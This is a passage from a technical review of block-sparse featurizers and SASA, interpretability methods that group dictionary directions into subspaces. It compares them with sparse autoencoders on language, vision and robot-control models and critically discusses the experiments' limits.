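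There is no corresponding theorem for sums of features, which is the case that matters in a language model. When several features are present, each block's length includes interference from the others, so the longest blocks may not be the right ones. The paper's data model assumes that subspaces overlap little enough to identify the right blocks. For $s$ active features, the largest cosine similarity between any two subspaces must be below $1/(2s-1)$, which is about 0.05 for ten features. In a trained GPT-2 SASA with ten active blocks, the median overlap between pairs of common blocks was 0.131. These are learned subspaces, not the language model's true features, but they are far from satisfying the assumption.

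Training may also fail to reach the global minimum. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a closely related design by Fel and colleagues and reports that features kept splitting across blocks even when they were uncorrelated in the data. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) likewise distinguishes between giving a block enough capacity for a concept and getting training to gather the concept there. It uses labeled objects to encourage the second.

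Dalili and Mahdavi further argue that whole subspaces take fewer examples to learn. For a feature in an $n$-dimensional activation space, they prove that

$$128\, d^2 \log\left(\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to estimate its subspace to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. A fixed dictionary that has split the feature into $N$ fragments needs roughly $N\log N$ samples before every fragment has been the best match at least once, and $N$ itself can grow very fast with $d$. A saving would be valuable because collecting activations dominates the cost. For a million tokens of Mistral 7B, it took about 197 seconds, compared with 8 for the SAE's own computations.

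The experiments are consistent with SASAs needing fewer training tokens and decoder directions than standard SAEs, but they do not isolate this effect. The SASAs used half as many of each as the published SAEs. Reconstruction quality was measured by the CE score, which is based on the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. A score of 100% means the loss is unchanged, and 0% means it is the same as when the activations are set to zero. SASA scored 97.1% on GPT-2, against 98.0% for the published SAE, and 95.1% on Mistral, against 94.1%. Other differences could also have affected these scores. The published SAEs used the older L1 design, and the one for Mistral had 285 active latents per token, compared with 80 active coordinates for SASA.

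### The matched comparison on GPT-2

For a more controlled test, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three other designs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They gave every dictionary 24,576 decoder directions and trained on 300 million tokens, with three random seeds. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 blocks of six. In the main setting, SASA had 20 active blocks, or 120 coordinates, and the other designs had 120 active latents.

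The researchers measured absorption, in which a feature's main latent fails to represent it and other latents do so instead. They used the first-letter test from Chanin and colleagues, in which a probe (a simple classifier) finds the direction in the activations that encodes, say, "starts with S", and further probes choose the main latents for that letter. Full absorption means that all the main latents are inactive while another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. Mean absorption also counts cases in which the main latents are active but too weak. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, added this measure after manual inspection showed that the original missed some cases.

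Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten concept families, each with 4 to 16 members. They checked whether the same units carry a family's common direction for all its members. Lower percentages are better.

| Design | First letter, mean | First letter, full | Family, mean | Family, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
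| SASA | 11.3 | 8.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |

SASA did best on every measure in this setting, but the first-letter results depend heavily on the setting. Across three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, SASA had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four of nine combinations, and its lead was largest in the one shown here. With 12,288 directions and 60 active coordinates, its mean absorption was 15.9%, compared with 11.0% for TopK. SASA was more consistent on concept families, where it had the lowest mean absorption in all nine combinations. However, its lead was only half a percentage point in the largest and least sparse dictionary, where its mean absorption was 58.1%.

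The absolute scores also depend on measurement details. The published Mistral SAE's mean first-letter absorption was 24.0% in the earlier version of the paper and 66.1% in the latest one.

SASA reconstructs activations less well for the same number of active coordinates. With dictionaries of 12,288 directions, the CE scores were:

| Active coordinates | TopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7 | 95.8 |
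| 60 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| 120 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| 240 | 99.8 | 99.3 |

SASA needed about four times as many active coordinates as TopK to reach a score of roughly 99.2%. Some disadvantage is expected, because SASA must activate six coordinates together even when the input needs only one.

Another test measured whether the units that identify a family also reveal which member is present. A classifier given the six coordinates of a single SASA block named the member correctly 86.2% of the time. The best of the other designs, BatchTopK, reached 68.9% with up to six latents. With 24 coordinates allowed, SASA reached 94.8% and BatchTopK 86.7%.

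SASA has no clear advantage in automated interpretability. In this test, a language model describes a unit from examples of text that activate it, and the score measures how well the description predicts the unit's activity on other text. In the earlier version's comparison, which also used the same data and token budget for all designs, SASA scored 0.833, TopK 0.831 and BatchTopK 0.840. The test uses only the size of a block's contribution, so it does not check whether positions inside the block have a meaning. *AbsTopK* (2025) omits this kind of test because other researchers have questioned its reliability.

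### Scoring a block against a single latent

The family test compares one block of six directions with one latent. If a "Monday" latent fires in place of a general weekday latent, an ordinary SAE's absorption score worsens. The same substitution between two coordinates of one SASA block doesn't change the score, so part of SASA's advantage comes from the choice of unit.

Scoring whole blocks is still reasonable, because a researcher using SASA would inspect blocks. Blocks also don't score higher simply because they are active more often, since 20 blocks out of 4,096 is the same share as 120 latents out of 24,576, about 0.5%. But the comparison cannot separate the benefit of training with blocks from the benefit of scoring six directions together. Clustering an ordinary SAE's latents into groups of six and scoring the groups would be one way to separate them.

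The first-letter test instead scores individual coordinates for every design. This seems stricter on SASA, because rotating the coordinates inside a block leaves its reconstructions unchanged, so a single coordinate may not correspond to anything meaningful. However, full absorption requires the main latents to be inactive, and a coordinate in an active block is almost never exactly zero. This may be why SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine combinations of size and sparsity, but the lowest mean absorption in only four.

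The member-prediction test matches the number of coordinates, but a latent is eligible only if it is active on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE has a separate latent for each day of the week, those seven latents could identify the day perfectly, but each would be excluded because it is active on only about a seventh of the examples. The results suggest that this restriction mattered. In the smaller dictionaries with 30 active latents, none of the three ordinary designs improved when the limit rose from six latents to 24, presumably because no more latents qualified. The test therefore shows that one SASA block represents both the family and its individual members, but it does not show that ordinary SAEs lack this information.

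SASA's coordinates can also be negative, so six of them can describe both ends of six axes, while an ordinary SAE would need twelve latents. An SAE designed for features with two opposite directions, such as AbsTopK, would be a closer comparison on this point. Unlike SASA, the baselines also had no warm-up phase and received unnormalized activations.

### Months and weekdays in Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether Mistral uses the subspaces that SASA finds, which the absorption tests do not show. They intervened on layer 8, using a SASA with 4,096 blocks of width eight. They selected the block that best distinguished month names from other text, and another for weekdays. Each prompt gave a sentence containing a month or weekday, then repeated it up to that name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the activation at the first mention of the name and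 measured the total probability of all month or weekday names as the next word.

In the first experiment, an unrelated noun such as "lamp" replaced the name, and the researchers added the selected block's average contribution at month or weekday names. They computed this average from four sentence templates and tested it on twelve others. As controls, they added vectors of the same length from the block that ranked second for the same concept, from the block for the other concept, and in random directions. At twice the average contribution, the probabilities were:

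| Vector added | Month names (%) | Weekday names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Selected block | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| Second-ranked block | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Block for the other concept | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Random direction | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The vectors also worked in sentences that called for a different kind of word. In prompts written for weekdays, the month vector raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%.

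In the second experiment, the researchers kept the name in the prompt and removed the part of the activation in the selected block's subspace. The probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, and the probability of a weekday name fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. None of the controls lowered either probability by more than two percentage points. One control subtracted a random vector of the same length as the removed part, so the size of the change does not explain the effect.

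These effects are specific and fairly large, but they concern the category rather than the position on the circle. Adding one average vector tests only a single direction, and the total probability of all months would not change if the model predicted the wrong month. About half of the original probability remained after the removal, so the model had other information it could use. Some of it may be in other blocks, and earlier layers may already have copied some of it to later words.

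Dalili and Mahdavi moved activations around the rings of days and months, which changed the model's probabilities for individual day and month names. They found these rings by applying PCA to the raw activations, so the experiment does not test the coordinates inside a SASA block.

A test on month names gave separate evidence about the geometry inside the blocks. The researchers selected units that responded to month names but rarely to other text, which gave 77 latents from the published SAE and 8 SASA blocks. Twelve of the latents dominated different parts of the month ring but accounted for only 28% of the selected latents' activity. In SASA, two blocks dominated the ring and accounted for 67% of the selected blocks' activity. The average positions of the twelve months inside the main block formed a complete ring in calendar order.

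Comparing the number of blocks with the number of latents overstates the difference, because each block has eight coordinates. The eight blocks contain 64 coordinates, close to the 77 latents, and the two dominant blocks contain 16, more than the twelve dominant latents. The advantage of the blocks is that one of them contains the whole ring, so nobody has to find and join the pieces after training.

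A block can also group too many concepts together. In GPT-2, one block of width six responded to days, months, years and seasons. PCA could separate these categories within the block, so the distinctions were preserved, but the block may still be a mixture of several features under Engels et al.'s definition. The published circle of months for this block is weak evidence of its geometry, because the researchers fitted a projection that sends twelve average positions toward evenly spaced points on a circle.

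### Block width and feature dimension

Dalili and Mahdavi varied block width while keeping 12,288 decoder directions and 120 active coordinates, so wider blocks meant fewer active blocks.

| Block width | CE score (%) | First letter, mean absorption (%) | Family, mean absorption (%) | Member prediction, 24 coordinates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 12.3 | 51.4 | 92.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 14.7 | 36.0 | 95.7 |
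| 6 | 98.5 | 15.1 | 25.5 | 95.7 |
| 8 | 98.4 | 13.2 | 5.1 | 91.4 |

Wider blocks greatly reduced family absorption but slightly worsened reconstruction. At width two, SASA did no better than the ordinary designs, whose scores at this size were between 49.7% and 52.2%. This pattern could arise because wide blocks capture families better, or because larger units have more chances to contain whatever absorbs the feature. First-letter absorption, measured on individual coordinates, showed no clear trend. Widening the blocks also did not always help. With 240 active coordinates, family absorption rose from 36.6% at width six to 50.5% at width eight.

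The researchers could compare blocks with the true features on the artificial data, where TopK had difficulty with 16-dimensional features. SASA used four active blocks of width eight, for a total of 32 active coordinates. The table shows the percentage of each feature's variance that the reconstructions explained.

| Feature dimension | TopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
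| 8 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| 12 | 94.3 | 84.1 |
| 16 | 47.1 | 83.0 |

SASA was far better than TopK for the largest features but worse for those with one, four or twelve dimensions. A 12-dimensional feature needs two blocks of width eight, but with four features present, only one block per feature was active on average. TopK could represent a larger feature with latents that a smaller one didn't need.

The researchers also report that SASA needed only 1.0 block for features of up to eight dimensions and about two for larger ones. They counted the blocks whose directions together span 90% of a feature's subspace, whereas their count of TopK latents depended on how much each latent contributed to the reconstruction, so the two counts are not comparable. The SASA count could be one even if two blocks each spanned the same feature and divided its inputs between them. The result shows that a block can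 contain a feature, but the count may fail to detect the kind of splitting that the single-feature theorem excludes.

The nuclear norm penalty only partly matched the rank of each block to the dimension of its feature. In another artificial dataset, features had one to eight dimensions and all blocks had width ten. A block's effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that account for 90% of the sum of their squares. For one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the average effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above one. For eight-dimensional features, the average fell from 8.1 to 7.9. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. A block's learned rank is therefore an unreliable guide to its feature's dimension, especially for features with few dimensions.

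## Block-sparse featurizers on vision models

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire proposed the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), a design for vision models that is very similar to SASA. They derived it from the additive mixture of manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds, and added the condition that each manifold lies in a flat $b$-dimensional subspace.

### From a prior to a penalty

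Let $z_g$ be the $b$ coordinates of an activation within subspace $g$. Fel and colleagues assume that each block is off ($z_g = 0$) with probability $1-\pi$, and that otherwise $z_g$ is drawn uniformly from a ball $\mathcal{B}_R$ of radius $R$. Blocks switch on independently of one another, and the activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension.

Under these assumptions, one can work out the most probable code for a given activation $x$. A block that is off adds $\log(1-\pi)$ to the log-probability of the code. A block that is on adds $\log\pi - \log \mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B}_R)$, wherever in the ball it lies. The log-probability therefore depends only on how many blocks are on. Combining this with the Gaussian noise and dropping constants, the most probable code minimizes

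$$\tfrac12\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B}_R)\right),$$

where the columns of $D_g$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, and $\|z\|_{2,0}$ is the number of active blocks. Switching on a block has a fixed cost, and moving around inside it costs nothing. A penalty on the number of active latents would instead charge three times for a three-dimensional feature, which makes it attractive to cover each part of the manifold with a single latent.

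Larger blocks usually have a higher threshold. With $\pi = 0.01$ and $R = 2$, a one-dimensional block must reduce the first term by about $6.0\,\sigma^2$ to be worth switching on, and a three-dimensional block by about $8.1\,\sigma^2$. But these thresholds depend on the unit of length, because the derivation compares the probability of being exactly zero with a density over a volume. If the unit were ten times smaller, the thresholds for the same data would be about $8.3\,\sigma^2$ and $15.0\,\sigma^2$, so the derivation justifies the form of the penalty but not its strength.

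The ball prior also doesn't describe curvature. It treats every point in a disk as equally likely, while a circle occupies only the rim. The prior describes the subspace that contains a manifold, so a researcher still has to examine the points inside a block to see their shape.

### The three variants

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues proposed three approximations. All three use a linear decoder that sums the contributions of the active blocks.

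| Variant | Encoder | Selection of blocks | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | linear, learned separately | keeps the $k$ longest blocks | learned freely, with a limit on size |
| Grassmannian | transpose of the decoder, times one learned scale | keeps the $k$ longest blocks | perpendicular within each block, length 1 |
| Group Lasso | linear, learned separately | shrinks every block's length by a learned threshold | learned freely |

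The Vanilla BSF closely resembles SASA without the nuclear norm penalty. The Grassmannian BSF is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. Its directions drift from perpendicular during training, so the algorithm corrects them every 20 steps. In the Group Lasso BSF, a block is off if its length is below its threshold. The loss includes a group norm penalty, but only while the number of active blocks is above a target.

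None of the three variants uses a rectifier. A rectifier would confine a block with $b$ perpendicular directions to $1/2^b$ of its subspace, or one eighth when $b = 3$. It would also make the choice of directions matter, even though a manifold has no preferred axes. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post for general readers, that removing the rectifier mattered for all three variants.

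A block's length shows how strongly a concept is present, like the activity of an ordinary latent, and its position shows which version of the concept it is. The coordinates could be rotated without changing the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues apply PCA to the block's contributions and use the principal components as axes. In their pictures, the first three components set the amounts of red, green and blue, so the color of an image region shows its position in the block.

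### Recovering known manifolds

The team first tested the methods on artificial data with 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the features were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, all rescaled to the same average size. The dimensions spanned by each feature add up to roughly 240, so the features have to overlap. Each data point was the sum of points from four randomly chosen features, without noise.

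For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, then measured the share of the feature's variance that this block reconstructed by itself. For the SAE, they used as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature had dimensions. They reported every method at its best settings.

| Method | Per-block $R^2$ | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| BSFs (range of the three variants) | 0.93–0.97 | – |
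| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Known subspaces (upper limit) | 0.99 | – |

The SAE was a Vanilla BSF with blocks of size one, so its activities could also be negative. Its low score therefore comes from treating directions separately, not from a rectifier.

As mentioned earlier, the repaired SMixAE has no nonlinearity and selects blocks separately for each input, and the repaired MFA adds its best-fitting subspaces instead of averaging them. These changes bring both methods closer to block sparsity.

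Fel and colleagues built the data to match their assumption, so every data point is a sparse sum of points in small subspaces, always with four active features. The best Vanilla BSF had 256 blocks of size four, with four active, which gave it enough blocks, enough dimensions in each and the right sparsity. The test shows that training can find such structure when it exists, which is not guaranteed, but it provides no evidence that real networks have it.

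In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram ran their own version of the test on the Grassmannian variant. They also created a harder dataset in which some features tended to occur together and compared the BSF with an SAE whose latents they grouped after training.

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
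| SAE, latents grouped with PCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF's advantage was larger when features were correlated, because the grouping methods rely on which latents are active together and can merge separate features that happen to co-occur. However, its score of 0.77 is well below the scores that Fel and colleagues reported, mainly because some manifolds split across blocks. In ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always fitted in one block, but other shapes did so only in some runs. Every feature fitted in one block in at least one run, so the BSF can learn all of them.

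When a feature split, it was almost always across two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs during training. The two blocks in a pair began to specialize in the feature at about the same time and at first became more similar, then moved apart as each learned variation that the other missed. The researchers say they do not fully understand why this happens.

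Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, even when there were as many blocks as features. Allowing too many active blocks made splitting worse. With four features present and eight blocks active, every feature was split. This is a serious problem for real networks, where the number of features present is unknown and probably varies between inputs.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the BSF selects blocks. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any whose subspace overlaps too much with one already chosen. Two blocks that share a feature can no longer be active together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature. Once their overlap is large enough, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

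### Comparing description lengths

Since reconstruction error alone cannot determine the best block size, Fel and colleagues used the minimum description length principle, which prefers the dictionary that describes the data in the fewest bits at a given accuracy. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, the length is

$$L = \underbrace{\log_2\binom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{L(z)}_{\text{coordinates}} + \underbrace{L(r)}_{\text{remaining error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}L(D)}_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

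The bits needed to describe the dictionary are divided among the $N$ activations it encodes. While its block is active, a coordinate with variance $v$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + v/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the permitted error. For example, a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the permitted error takes 2 bits.

Specifying what is active takes fewer bits with blocks than with individual latents. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE of the same size has 3,000 latents, and identifying 30 active ones takes about 239 bits. Both descriptions also need 30 coordinates.

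The team set the permitted error by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, more and more coarsely. DINOv3 divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and produces an activation of 768 numbers for each. Simple classifiers trained on the original activations could still identify and outline objects when the rounded activations retained about 80% of the variance. Estimating depth required about 90%. A dictionary that retains the same percentage may lose more useful information, because it can omit a rare feature entirely, while rounding damages all directions a little.

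The researchers then trained 96 versions of each variant on DINOv3, with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. At the 80% level, the Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than its one-dimensional counterpart at every dictionary size and sparsity. The best block size was between two and four, and it fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. The Group Lasso BSF could use the largest blocks. The best size for the Vanilla BSF was one, two or three, so in some settings single directions gave the shortest description. The differences near the minimum were small, so the researchers trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

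Each curve in this comparison keeps the number of units and the number of active units fixed while block size increases. Naming the active units therefore takes the same number of bits for latents and blocks, and the saving comes from a smaller remaining error, so the comparison does not directly measure the saving in the example above. A BSF with blocks of size three also has three times as many directions and active coordinates as its one-dimensional baseline, although the description length accounts for them. The Grassmannian variant's baseline is an SAE whose encoder must be the transpose of its decoder. This constraint, which a standard SAE does not have, may partly explain why blocks helped the Grassmannian variant more than they helped the Vanilla variant.

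MFA needed many more bits than the Grassmannian BSF because it spreads its weights over many regions. Keeping only the most probable region for each activation reduced the number of bits considerably and had little effect on accuracy.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block may not use all of its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how many it uses with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if a block's coordinates vary along a single direction and $b$ if they vary equally in all $b$ directions. In DINOv3, the average stable rank leveled off between two and four, even for blocks of size 16. In their post, they conclude from about 32,000 blocks that most concepts in vision models are two- to four-dimensional, and suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional scenes images depict.

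The estimate of three dimensions depends heavily on the measure. It comes from the stable rank, which can be low when one direction dominates, even if the block also varies in many others. The team also computed the effective rank, which gives more weight to small components. For blocks of size 16, the effective rank was 60% to 66% of the block size in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants, or about ten dimensions, and about 17% in the Group Lasso variant, or just under three. A typical block therefore has about three strong dimensions and, in two of the variants, a long tail of weaker ones. The weaker dimensions may matter if, as Olah suspects, networks bend manifolds through extra dimensions to keep neighboring points apart.

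A block's dimension can also differ from that of the concept it represents. In their artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had merged up to three one-dimensional features, and a block that merged three would look three-dimensional. Conversely, when a manifold splits across two blocks, each appears to have fewer dimensions than the manifold. To avoid merging, they tried a dictionary with a mix of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. The larger blocks tended to have greater lengths, so they were selected too often. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size favored the one-dimensional blocks too much. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training did not find it because features became attached to blocks of the wrong size early on.

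### The curve block in InceptionV1

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at particular orientations. Gorton later used an SAE to find detectors for orientations that the neurons did not cover. Each neuron or SAE latent responds to only a narrow part of the 360-degree range. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with blocks of size 16 and found a single block that was active at every orientation.

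They then showed the network artificial curves at each angle $\theta$ and split the block's contribution into Fourier components:

$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big),$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors. The component with $\omega = 1$ goes around once as the curve makes a full turn. The component with $\omega = 2$ repeats every 180 degrees, so it is the same for a curve and its upside-down version, and the one with $\omega = 3$ repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues use the second component to explain why some of the curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations.

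A Fourier series can describe any repeating response, including noise, so the team compared the block with a null baseline. They kept the first component of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block.

| | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ | $\omega = 3$ | $\omega = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response (%) | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
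| Curve block (%) | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First component plus noise (%) | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The higher components are far too strong to be noise, and the block did not create them, since the network's own response contains even more of them. However, any set of detectors that each respond to a limited range of angles produces higher Fourier components, and the baseline does not rule out this simpler explanation. For example, if identical detectors are evenly spaced around the circle and their responses are bell curves with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the first three components account for about 64%, 28% and 7% of the variance. The higher components may therefore be another description of the narrow responses that researchers already knew about. Showing that the network represents half-turn symmetry as a separate property would require testing how later layers use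 the second component.

The result shows that one block can describe orientation in place of many detectors. The block has 16 dimensions, so it can represent a curve that bends through many more dimensions than a flat circle does.

### Objects and lighting in DINOv3

To see whether blocks in DINOv3 correspond to recognizable concepts, Fel and colleagues looked, for each of the 1,000 object classes in the ImageNet photo dataset, for the block that best detected it. They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and recall. Blocks did better than SAE latents at every sparsity level, and larger blocks did better than smaller ones.

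This comparison favors blocks because the researchers used the labels to fit the most useful direction inside the block for each class, while an SAE latent has only one direction. Larger blocks give the fit more freedom, so some of the advantage may come from the labels rather than from a closer match between blocks and concepts.

Blocks also produced smoother maps of where a concept appears in an image. With 64 active units, maps from blocks of size four were about five times smoother than maps from single latents. Classifiers trained on all the coordinates of a dictionary were better at naming objects than classifiers trained on the original activations, but they were not better at outlining objects or estimating depth.

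In the most controlled test, the researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, another followed the amount of shadow it cast, and both were active for all twelve models. The length of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness at every height of the sun.

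This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from object identity. It is weaker evidence for multidimensional features, because the main measurement uses the block's length, a single number that an ordinary latent could also provide. Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would break lighting into many directions, but they do not report the same test for an SAE. They also chose the two blocks using the same renderings that illustrate them, and did not confirm the match on a separate set of objects.

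Many of the paper's other examples are purely visual. One block covers cabbages and cauliflowers, and images generated along a path through it change gradually from leaves to florets. Other blocks cover the parts of an arch, or of a hand holding something. The researchers selected these examples, so they show what a block can contain but not how many blocks are equally coherent.

Later work suggests that concepts in DINOv3 are often spread over several blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs with blocks of size three on DINOv3 and CLIP. They found blocks for color, position and shape in artificial images, and changing these blocks affected the features they represented. But most features were split across blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a clear effect.

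In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo measured how much of the difference between the average activations over an object and over the background a single block could reconstruct. With 4,096 blocks of size twelve, the figure for a Vanilla BSF was 21.4%. It rose to 42.8% when they used labeled objects to initialize blocks and added training losses that rewarded concentrating each object in one block, but the share of variance that the whole dictionary explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. Initialization alone raised the single-block figure only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from the added losses.

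Language models also judged whether the image regions that most strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. They agreed that the regions did for 59.9% of pairs from the Vanilla BSF and 93.4% from the guided version. These dictionaries had only 75 blocks, one for each labeled category, so the unguided blocks probably had to combine concepts that a larger dictionary would separate. A low score for objects also doesn't necessarily mean the BSF failed, because DINOv3 may represent a dog as a combination of fur, legs and ears, and training a BSF only to reconstruct activations doesn't require it to put them in one block.

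### Steering image generation in SDXL

Fel and colleagues tested whether a network uses what a block contains, which correlations with objects and lighting do not show. They trained a Grassmannian BSF on SDXL, a diffusion model that generates an image from a text description by gradually removing noise. During four steps of generating a picture of a pretzel, they set the contribution of a pretzel block to a chosen position in the block. Different positions produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

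They repeated this with blocks for a hat, a man and a cup of coffee. To move along the cloud of points inside a block, they fitted a Kohonen map, a flexible two-dimensional grid whose neighboring points lie close together in the cloud. They generated one image for each point on the grid. Neighboring images look alike, and the hats vary in brim, crown and orientation. The paper notes that the two axes of the grid have no separate meanings, so a user can explore the variations but cannot adjust the brim and crown independently.

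The images show that changing a block's position changes the image SDXL generates. Fel and colleagues did not measure image quality, how reliably a position produces a given variation, or how much else in the picture changes. They also did not compare these changes with moving the same distance along a few SAE directions. They argue that staying within the dense parts of a block avoids unnatural images, but they infer this from their assumptions and did not measure it.

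They also doubt that the same kind of block suits every network, and suspect it would suit language and video poorly, where features can depend on order and time. The SASA results show that blocks can be useful in language models, but there are also signs of difficulty. *bsf_070926* (2026), a brief description of a Vanilla BSF trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, reports that only 362 of the BSF's 4,096 blocks ever became active. About eight were always on and accounted for roughly half of the total energy. The blocks had 64 dimensions each, far more than the best sizes for DINOv3, so the problem may be the settings rather than the use of blocks for language.

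## Block-sparse featurizers on robot control models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the banana" and the robot's current state, and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of them, and the model predicts again from new images. The approach took off with Google's RT-2 in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2 to the arrival of GPT-3. Many VLAs combine a language model that can process images with a separate module that generates movements. *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) likens this module to the brain's motor cortex.

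*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the Vanilla BSF to three vision-language-action models (VLAs). Robots allow tests that static images do not. Researchers can edit a feature and see whether the arm reaches for a different object, and whether the edit still works as the scene changes. They can also compare positions inside a block with measured quantities, such as how far the gripper is open.

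Aiden Swann co-wrote both this study and the paper by Fel and colleagues that introduced BSFs, so the study is not independent of the method's developers. Nine of the study's authors also worked on Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), and Goodfire offers a version of its interpretability product for robotics.

### Models, data and a stronger baseline

The researchers trained BSFs and SAEs on activations from the language-model part of each VLA:

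- MolmoAct2, from the Allen Institute for AI, at every odd-numbered layer from 1 to 35;
- π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, at every odd-numbered layer from 1 to 17;
- MolmoBot, which its developers trained entirely in simulation, at five layers.

The activations for the first two came from DROID, a collection of about 75,000 recorded episodes of robot arms handling objects in varied real settings.

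Earlier SAEs for VLAs used much less detailed data. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, averaged the activations of all tokens at each moment into one vector. For π0.5, this meant pooling about 768 image tokens with the instruction and the robot's state. They considered a moment the natural unit of robot behavior, and storing every token from one layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. Their 2,000 DROID episodes produced 567,088 vectors.

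The new study kept every token separate and used about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. This is about 90 times as many vectors, but not necessarily more moments. In MolmoAct2, a single moment produces at least 275 tokens, 196 from the external camera and 79 from the text, so 52 million tokens would cover fewer than 200,000 complete moments. The larger dataset mainly adds spatial detail and more varied episodes.

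*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides independent evidence that averaging can discard information a robot needs. Averaging the 50 action tokens of π0.5 before applying an SAE reduced task success from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance. However, those tokens belong to the module that generates movements, and another VLA, SmolVLA, worked about equally well with or without averaging.

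### Reconstruction at matched sparsity

In the main comparison, the BSF had 21 active blocks of size three and the SAE had 63 active latents, so both used 63 coordinates per token. Their dictionaries had about the same number of directions. As in Fel and colleagues' test on artificial data, the SAE was a Vanilla BSF with blocks of size one. The researchers trained it on the same data and in the same way as the BSF it was compared with.

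The researchers measured reconstruction on layer 13 of MolmoAct2 by the share of variance explained and by how much the probability of the recorded actions changed when reconstructions replaced the activations. Larger blocks did better on both measures, but the researchers fixed the number of active blocks here, so larger blocks also had more active coordinates. This result therefore does not show that the activations have block structure.

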